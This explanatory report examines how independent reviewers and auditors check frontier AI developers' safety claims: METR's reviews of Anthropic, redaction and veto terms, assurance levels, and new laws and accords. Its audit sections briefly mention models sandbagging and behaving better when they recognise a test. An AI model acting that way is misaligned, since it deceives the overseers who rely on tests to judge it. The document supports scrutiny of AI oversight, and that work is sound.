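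In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claims about automated research. Anthropic could redact the text and veto publication. It let METR publish some serious criticisms, which suggests it did not insist on praise. But a veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because reviewers may soften passages they expect to cause trouble. Readers also see only the reviews the company has allowed.

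METR obtained better terms for another report that month. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about the industry. The companies could redact information about themselves but could not veto the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

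| | World Bank's IEG | METR's review of Anthropic, May 2026 | METR's Frontier Risk Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The board approves the budget | No fee, but free access and credits | No fee, but free access and credits |
| Choice of subject | IEG, under pressure from the board | A section of Anthropic's own report | METR designed the assessment |
| Evidence | Bank records and staff, by right | What Anthropic agreed to supply | What each company agreed to supply |
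| Publication | Managers can comment but not block | Anthropic could redact and veto | Companies could redact or withdraw, but not veto |
| Cost of an adverse finding | Poor relations with staff | Possible loss of access | Possible loss of access |

The companies could also withdraw silently from the Frontier Risk Report at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information. Each could therefore keep its own bad results out of the report without stopping publication. Suppose six companies join such a review and the reviewer finds serious problems at three. If two of the three leave, the published report covers four companies and describes serious problems at one. Readers will think that a quarter of the companies have serious problems, when half of the original six do.

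Readers would learn more if METR could name the companies that withdrew, because they could then ask why those companies had left. But a cautious company might refuse to join on those terms. METR let companies withdraw without being named partly because it relies on good working relationships with them.

Redactions raised a similar difficulty. METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. It also said they had removed some interesting details that supported key claims, and that it had not marked every one of these cuts. METR decided which redactions were important enough to mention, and it set a relatively high bar for objecting to them.

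METR also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A careful reviewer should cut weak and irrelevant claims, whether they are criticism or praise. Suppose a draft contains ten doubtful criticisms and ten doubtful compliments, each with a 70% chance of being true. A reviewer who cuts only the criticisms will remove seven true statements on average, and the report will look more favorable than the evidence supports. METR did not say that it treated compliments more leniently, but its dependence on the companies gave it a reason to do so.

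Readers know about these compromises because METR disclosed them. Another reviewer could accept the same terms, keep quiet about them and look more independent.

### Questions that need a reason

Control over evidence also affects which questions a reviewer asks. A METR employee who ran the Frontier Risk Report process writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that METR had to work out in advance what it wanted to argue about risk, then write questions with an obvious connection to that argument. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people cannot read, but it could not simply ask a company for a detailed description of its training process, which might have revealed a danger that nobody at METR had considered.

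Each company's contacts passed the draft answers to their superiors, and lawyers and communications staff looked at them before METR received an official response. A friend of the METR employee compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" A company can answer such questions honestly and still have problems it doesn't know about.

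Secrecy also limited discussion within METR. For months, while the companies decided what to redact, only a small group of its staff could see all the information and discuss it. When they could talk to more colleagues, new considerations and ways of framing the problem came up, according to Planned Obsolescence. Secrecy can therefore make a review worse as well as harder to check, because fewer people can notice mistakes before publication.

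### Terms for other outside testers

Other testers work under varying terms. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers in late 2025. It gave no details of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Much of its information on the other five came from a survey of the companies, so the comparison relies partly on the developers' own account of how much freedom they give outside testers.

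| Developer | Longest continuous access before release | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not given | Testers may publish after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI | Two to three weeks | Company approval for tests before release, but none for independent tests of a released model |
| Google DeepMind | Three to five weeks | Google's own experts write the reports |
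| xAI | More than five weeks | Testers may publish after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai | Not given | Testers may publish without approval once the model is out |

Under OpenAI's terms, outside testers choose between early access and freedom to publish. Those who test a model before its release may find a problem while OpenAI can still fix it, but they sign a non-disclosure agreement and need approval to publish. If they wait for the release, they can test the model independently and publish without permission. OpenAI also has the final say over what its system card includes from a tester's report, although it lets testers check its summary for factual errors.

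Google DeepMind pays its outside testers and does not name them. They choose their own methods, but Google's staff review the outputs, rate how severe the harms are and write the reports. The testers may be frank with Google, but the public cannot tell whether they agree with the published version. Payment is probably a smaller problem than Google's control over the reports, because a paid tester who can publish freely would give the public more assurance than an unpaid one whose findings appear only in the company's words.

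Testers also need to keep their questions secret from the developer. If a company can record the test questions, it could train its next model on them, which would raise the scores even if the model were no safer. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai do not log or keep testers' inputs and outputs. Anthropic also offers access under which it stores no content, and OpenAI does so on request if technically feasible.

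### Who can check the reviewer

Developers have serious reasons for redacting reviews. Anthropic, for example, cited commercial secrecy and the risk of speeding up rivals when it redacted METR's report on the pace of its research. If AI is making research dangerously fast, a precise account of how would help anyone who wants to do the same. Anthropic therefore had the strongest reason to remove the passages that best supported METR's concern.

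But outsiders then have to trust METR's judgement, as METR acknowledged. They must also trust that Anthropic removed only what it had to. It is hard to guess which way the company would want to skew the result, because news of fast progress might attract investors to its planned share sale but also alarm governments.

Development banks also keep some evaluations from the public, for similar commercial reasons. But the full report still goes to a board with authority over the managers, whereas METR submitted its full report to Anthropic, the company it had assessed. A second reviewer, bound by the same secrecy, could read the full text and say publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers, but two organisations would have had a chance to catch any mistake.

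A more radical solution is to abolish most of the secrets. The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would open their AI research to each other. The METR employee who writes on Planned Obsolescence likes the idea because researchers at rival companies have the expertise and the motive to spot dangerous practices. But the writer concedes that it would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China, and expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors.

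### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. They could follow up on a surprising remark or look at a training record without first explaining why it might matter. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading AI developers to accept them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea, and both companies committed to it.

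METR had already tried something similar on a small scale, at the suggestion of a member of Anthropic's staff. One METR employee spent three weeks inside the company looking for weaknesses in its defences. According to Planned Obsolescence, he could not share any findings with colleagues and hid his reactions in meetings with his own manager. He had far better access than someone who sends a questionnaire, but nobody at METR could tell him if he had misunderstood something or become too sympathetic to the company.

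Working inside a company helps a reviewer understand how things are done, but it can also affect their judgement. A reviewer who eats lunch with the researchers will learn which experiments worry them, but may find it harder to write that they have been careless. The reviewer also loses more if the company ends the arrangement, because there is no other way to see the evidence.

The World Bank's experience suggests that reviewers can be independent while working inside the organisation they review. Evaluators in its Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) work inside the Bank and can later take other jobs there. Their main protection is that managers cannot dismiss the head of IEG, cut its budget or stop its reports. An AI developer could give embedded evaluators similar protection through a fixed-term contract that gives them the right to see certain records and to publish their conclusions without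 the company's approval. The contract could also bar them from taking a job at the company for some years afterwards.

An AI company's board would be less neutral in overseeing evaluators than the World Bank's board, which answers to governments. Directors of a private developer have a duty to its owners, who may lose money if an evaluator's report delays a product. Evaluators would therefore be better protected if an outside body, rather than the board, had the power to appoint them.

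So far AI developers have largely kept the choice of reviewer to themselves. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Dario Amodei singled out METR as suitable in his essay calling for embedded evaluators. METR may well be the best candidate, since few organisations know as much about testing AI models. But it already depends on Anthropic for access, and it now also risks losing its position as the company's preferred evaluator.

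On 5 November, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR's eleven-week study of the company's research was separate from the promised embedding and had begun well before it. He called the study a good illustration of why embedded evaluators would be useful. He did not name any evaluators, give a start date or say whether Anthropic could veto what they publish.

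## Whether independent review can give assurance

Assurance is justified confidence in a claim, given to people who cannot check it themselves. A hospital that buys an AI model cannot find out whether the model would help someone build a biological weapon, so it has to rely on the developer or on somebody who has checked the developer's claim. A favourable review deserves more confidence when the reviewer was more likely to catch a false claim.

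Suppose developers make 100 safety claims and 20 of them are false. A reviewer who catches 30% of false claims, and never objects to a true one, will reject six claims and endorse 94, of which 14 are false. The chance that an endorsed claim is false is about 15%, down from 20% before the review. A reviewer who catches 90% will reject 18 claims and endorse 82, of which two, or about 2%, are false. Both reviewers would publish the same verdict on the claims they endorse.

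Readers almost never know a reviewer's success rate. They can more easily find out what the reviewer did, and auditors in other fields grade assurance on that basis.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Financial auditors distinguish between limited and reasonable assurance. Suppose a retailer reports $10 million of stock. To give limited assurance, the auditor mainly asks managers how they counted it and compares the figure with sales and with last year's stock. To give reasonable assurance, the auditor also gathers direct evidence, for example by visiting the warehouses and counting a sample of the goods.

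An auditor giving limited assurance states that they found nothing to suggest the figure is wrong, while an auditor giving reasonable assurance states that the figure is right in all important respects. Reasonable assurance is a high standard but not a guarantee, because a sample can miss errors and managers can forge records.

A World Bank validation resembles limited assurance, while a field evaluation comes closer to reasonable assurance.

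*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the public tends to believe a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors see their task as more modest. Readers of AI reviews could easily make a similar mistake and take "We found no evidence that the model can do this" to mean "the model cannot do this", although a reviewer could truthfully write the first sentence after a very brief look.

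### Four levels of assurance for AI

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. At higher levels, auditors spend more time, see more of the company and accept fewer of its claims without checking them.

| Level | Time | What auditors can see | What they still take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, with and without safety filters, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–$600,000 |
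| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Samples of training and testing logs, records of computing power, internal safety documents, staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and safety decisions, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
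| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor runs tests for dangerous abilities and makes some attempts to get past the safeguards. The audit can reveal abilities that standard tests bring out, or an obvious conflict between a company's policy and its documents. It will probably miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, and it cannot find a model the company has not mentioned.

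At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests to see whether staff ran them as described. They also look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly, and check that the model they tested is the one customers use. These steps can expose careless work and selective reporting of favourable results, but could still miss sophisticated fraud.

Auditors need AAL-3 to catch most deliberate concealment. One tool they use is compute accounting, a tally of how a company uses its computing power. Suppose a company's chips could perform 100 units of work in a year and training a large model takes 20. If auditors can account for 95 units, the remaining 5 are too few to have trained a secret model of that size, but if they can account for only 70, the company could have trained one. At this level, the company can no longer pay the auditors itself, and an oversight body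 inspects the auditors' work.

AAL-4 is for situations in which each side expects the other to cheat, such as a safety agreement between the United States and China. Several teams would work independently, take sample chips apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers.

Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at AAL-1. They count METR's first review of an Anthropic sabotage report, published in October 2025, among the earliest examples. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of highly capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments, and they were very unsure of both dates.

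METR's later study of Anthropic's research pace went beyond AAL-1 in its use of internal records, but METR did not rerun a sample of the company's tests, which an AAL-2 auditor would have done. A single level therefore doesn't fully describe a review that examines only some of the evidence closely.

The levels are also defined by what auditors do, so they don't show how often auditors succeed. Researchers could measure the success rate by planting known errors in a set of safety reports and counting how many each team of auditors found. Several of the paper's many co-authors work at organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably have more work if developers adopted the proposal. This is no reason to reject it, but a test with planted errors would be better evidence than the judgement of potential auditors that a $1 million audit is worth the extra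 money.

### What developers want from outsiders

AI developers fund the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so its publications are a good guide to what developers want from outside assessment. The Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor might rerun the developer's tests, examine whether they measure the right thing, or follow the argument from the results to the safety claim. Each method misses some problems. Rerunning a bad test reproduces a bad result, and an assessor who only reads the test's design will not notice mistakes staff made when running it. An assessor who follows the whole argument learns how the safeguards should work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

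In a robustness assessment, outsiders use their own methods or try to break through the safeguards as an attacker would. Agreement between two teams that used different methods is stronger evidence than agreement between two that ran the same test. But the result depends heavily on the assessors' skill, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that even expert teams can miss an attack that someone else finds after release.

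Supplementation means using outside expertise that the developer lacks. For example, a developer without biologists might hire some to design a test of laboratory knowledge. This can improve the developer's self-rating, but it gives the public no independent assurance, because the developer still interprets the result. A company that reports having "worked with outside experts" may have used them only in this way.

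The Frontier Model Forum's account favours developers in some details. It says assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", but a reviewer cannot judge what is necessary without knowing what the company has withheld. It also allows a company's own staff to carry out some robustness assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that did the original work. These staff may do good work, but they still depend on the company for their jobs.

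### The argument in five premises

The case for relying on an independent review can be set out as an argument with five premises:

1. The reviewer sees the evidence on which the developer's claim rests.
2. That evidence could have shown the claim to be false.
3. The reviewer would notice if the evidence were incomplete or staged.
4. The reviewer can publish an adverse finding.
5. The finding still holds for the system in use.

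If all five are true, a favourable review is a good reason to believe the claim. A failure of any one can make the review nearly worthless, so the chance of catching a false claim may be much lower than each premise suggests on its own. Suppose each of the first four has an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

The public would then learn about only 41% of false claims. In the example of 100 claims with 20 false ones, the chance that an endorsed claim is false would fall from 20% to about 13%.

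Reviewers may not see the evidence they need. Developers decide what to hand over, and METR found that they may expect a reason for each question. A reviewer can also study the wrong part of a company. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its public product well but stores the model insecurely, so that thieves could copy the model and run it without safeguards.

Other industries have ways to deal with secrecy. Before a merger, a small team can study a rival's confidential records in a closed room without passing them on to colleagues who set prices. If a company refuses without good reason to release a record, an auditor can treat the refusal as evidence and withhold a favourable opinion. A reviewer who lacks full access can still endorse a narrower claim, such as "this model failed these tests", without judging the company's overall safety.

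**Evidence that could count against the claim.** A test is informative only if a dangerous model is less likely to pass it than a safe one. If both would pass nine times out of ten, a pass is no evidence that a model is safe. Anthropic's staff survey had this weakness, and so does a completion report that claims higher farm incomes without income data.

Reviewers can guard against this by asking, before anyone runs a test, which result would change the developer's mind. The developer also has to stick to the answer. When Claude Opus 4.6 scored just above Anthropic's cut-off for one group of research tasks, the company still rated the risk very low, relying mainly on the survey.

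The evidence reviewers see may be incomplete or staged. METR's early reviews relied largely on the developer's good faith, and auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 do not claim to catch a developer determined to deceive them. Even if the developer is honest, the model may recognise a test and behave better than usual.

Random sampling makes it harder for a company to hide incidents from an auditor. Suppose a company has 1,000 records of internal incidents, five of which are serious and missing from its report. The company can leave out all five if it picks which 100 records the auditor sees. If the auditor instead draws 100 at random, the chance of finding at least one is about 41%, and it rises to 83% with 300 records. The company could still defeat this method by deleting the five records first, but then more employees would have to keep quiet. Records of a model's ordinary work may also reveal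 some of what the tests missed.

A company that can veto or redact a review, or withdraw from it silently, can keep its worst results from the public. Even an auditor that is free to publish can hold back bad results if it depends on the company for income. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients.

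People outside a company gain no assurance from findings they cannot read, though an unpublished review can still be useful because it may lead the company to fix a fault. One remedy is to announce every review before it starts, so that readers notice if no report follows. Another is to publish a redacted version and send the full text to a regulator, which protects trade secrets while letting someone outside the company read all of the reviewer's reasons.

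Testers may never see the final version of an AI system, as happened with the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and later changes can undermine a finding even if the model stays the same. A company might let the model use a web browser, loosen a filter or send some customers' questions to a different model. Each change could create a risk that nobody tested for.

Auditors can respond by stating when their conclusion expires. Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check by how fast its subject changes, perhaps reviewing a company's management once a year, the model after each major release or serious incident, and filters and settings continuously with automated tools. A conclusion would lapse as soon as one of its main assumptions stopped being true. This is a good answer in principle, but reviews of AI developers so far have been one-off assessments.

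### A partial check, a cover or a legal duty

People who accept these objections still disagree about what to do. The Frontier Model Forum treats outside assessment as a useful addition to a company's own safety work, not a replacement for it. On this view, a reviewer who finds some errors is better than no reviewer. The record supports this. A question from METR led Anthropic to correct its account of how it had trained its models, and Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found problems that developers fixed before release.

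Critics worry that a weak check can be worse than no check if people rely on it too much. Suppose a review reduces the chance that a safety claim is false from 20% to 15%. If a government cancels its own tests as a result, and those tests would have reduced the chance to 5%, the public is less safe than it would have been without the review. The company can also quote the reviewer's agreement in its advertising and leave out the reservations. American regulators let Boeing certify much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and Brundage and colleagues treat the two crashes that followed as a warning about self-certification.

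This criticism is strongest where a developer chooses the reviewer, the subject and the published text. It applies less to METR's reviews, since METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Readers who know only that METR agreed with Anthropic's rating may still be more confident in it than METR was.

Others think review can work only as a legal duty. If it is voluntary, a company that expects a bad result can decline. The most careful companies then pay for audits and have their faults exposed, while less careful rivals make the same safety claims without being audited. Some industries have asked for regulation for this reason. American airline pioneers supported the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought people would not trust aeroplanes without federal safety standards. In medicine, the law came after a drug called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

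Voluntary checks can succeed if buyers insist on them. Underwriters Laboratories built a business on certifying consumer products because people avoided goods without a trusted mark. Large customers and insurers could put similar pressure on AI developers. But most people at risk from a biological weapon are not the developer's customers, so the developer has less commercial reason to pay for their safety.

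A legal duty would not make all five premises true. A legislature can give auditors access to records, protect their right to publish and require a review every year, but it cannot make a test informative or stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. Enron's auditors had a legal duty too, and it did not prevent their failure. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing, because governments struggle to hire enough experts. A public body would set standards and could bar auditors who do the job badly.

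### What laws and agreements require

An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own policy or whether its safety claims are true. Suppose a developer promises to test every new model on 50 hacking tasks and to add safeguards if the model solves more than 25. One model solves 18, and the developer releases it without extra safeguards. An auditor who checks compliance will confirm that the developer kept its promise, but the model could still be capable of dangerous hacking if the tasks were badly chosen.

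| Measure | Force | Main question for the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Did the developer comply with its own framework and the act? |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Do the company's controls work as the company intends? |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign, but a route to showing compliance with EU law | How much risk does the model pose? |
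| California SB 813 (2025 text) | Bill for voluntary certification | Does the developer meet the certifier's standards? |
| California AB 1405 (2025 text) | Bill to regulate auditors | Is the auditor independent and properly registered? |

Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) gives the vote in the state's House as 110 to 0. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and a large frontier developer as a company that trains such models and had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous year. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost such a company less than 0.2% of that revenue.

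These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. From 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later, they must also hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Akerman says the audits are meant to check whether developers follow their stated protocols, which the earlier laws in California and New York had no clear mechanism for doing.

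Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the act as requiring an "independent audit of compliance" with its section on frameworks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives a wider scope, covering all the act's obligations and the company's internal controls. On either reading, the auditor mainly checks compliance, so an auditor could find that a company followed a weak framework perfectly, although the audit report must also make recommendations.

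The act gives auditors more access than any voluntary arrangement has so far. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must supply all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and that payment cannot depend on the result. But the developer still hires the auditor, so it could replace a critical one the following year.

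According to Clark Hill, another law firm, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report, and send both to the state, within 30 days of receiving the report. A company therefore cannot simply suppress a bad audit. But an annual audit is slow for an industry that releases several models a year.

The White House accord covers more of the industry, since the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive their reports.

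The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a description of the outside auditor's task, which is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This requires more than checking paperwork, because a filter can be documented but switched off. But the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If it designs a monitor to catch half of all hacking attempts and the monitor does so, the auditor can give it a clean report.

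Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and that the companies will meet to develop standards themselves. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the four commitments do not include publishing the report. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thought the controls and audits should give people more confidence in the technology. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described part of the terms as "police yourselves". The signatories did accept that it might make sense to make the steps law later.

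The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to testing whether a safety claim is true. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. Developers could continue to qualify for the second exception for some time because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, few organisations can do such work.

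Two California bills took other approaches in their 2025 versions. SB 813 would let private bodies set safety standards and certify developers that meet them. Certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits. How much assurance a certificate gave would depend on the standards, and certifiers might set easy ones to attract customers. AB 1405 would set up a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. It addresses auditors' independence but doesn't specify what an audit should examine.

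Illinois will need auditors before it can learn whether its AI oversight law works. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start gives auditors about a year and a half to build expertise. The rules may also change before the law takes effect. Miller (2026), in *Illinois AI oversight law enacted, but questions loom over implementation*, reports that the developers' lobbyists plan to work with legislators on amendments before then.
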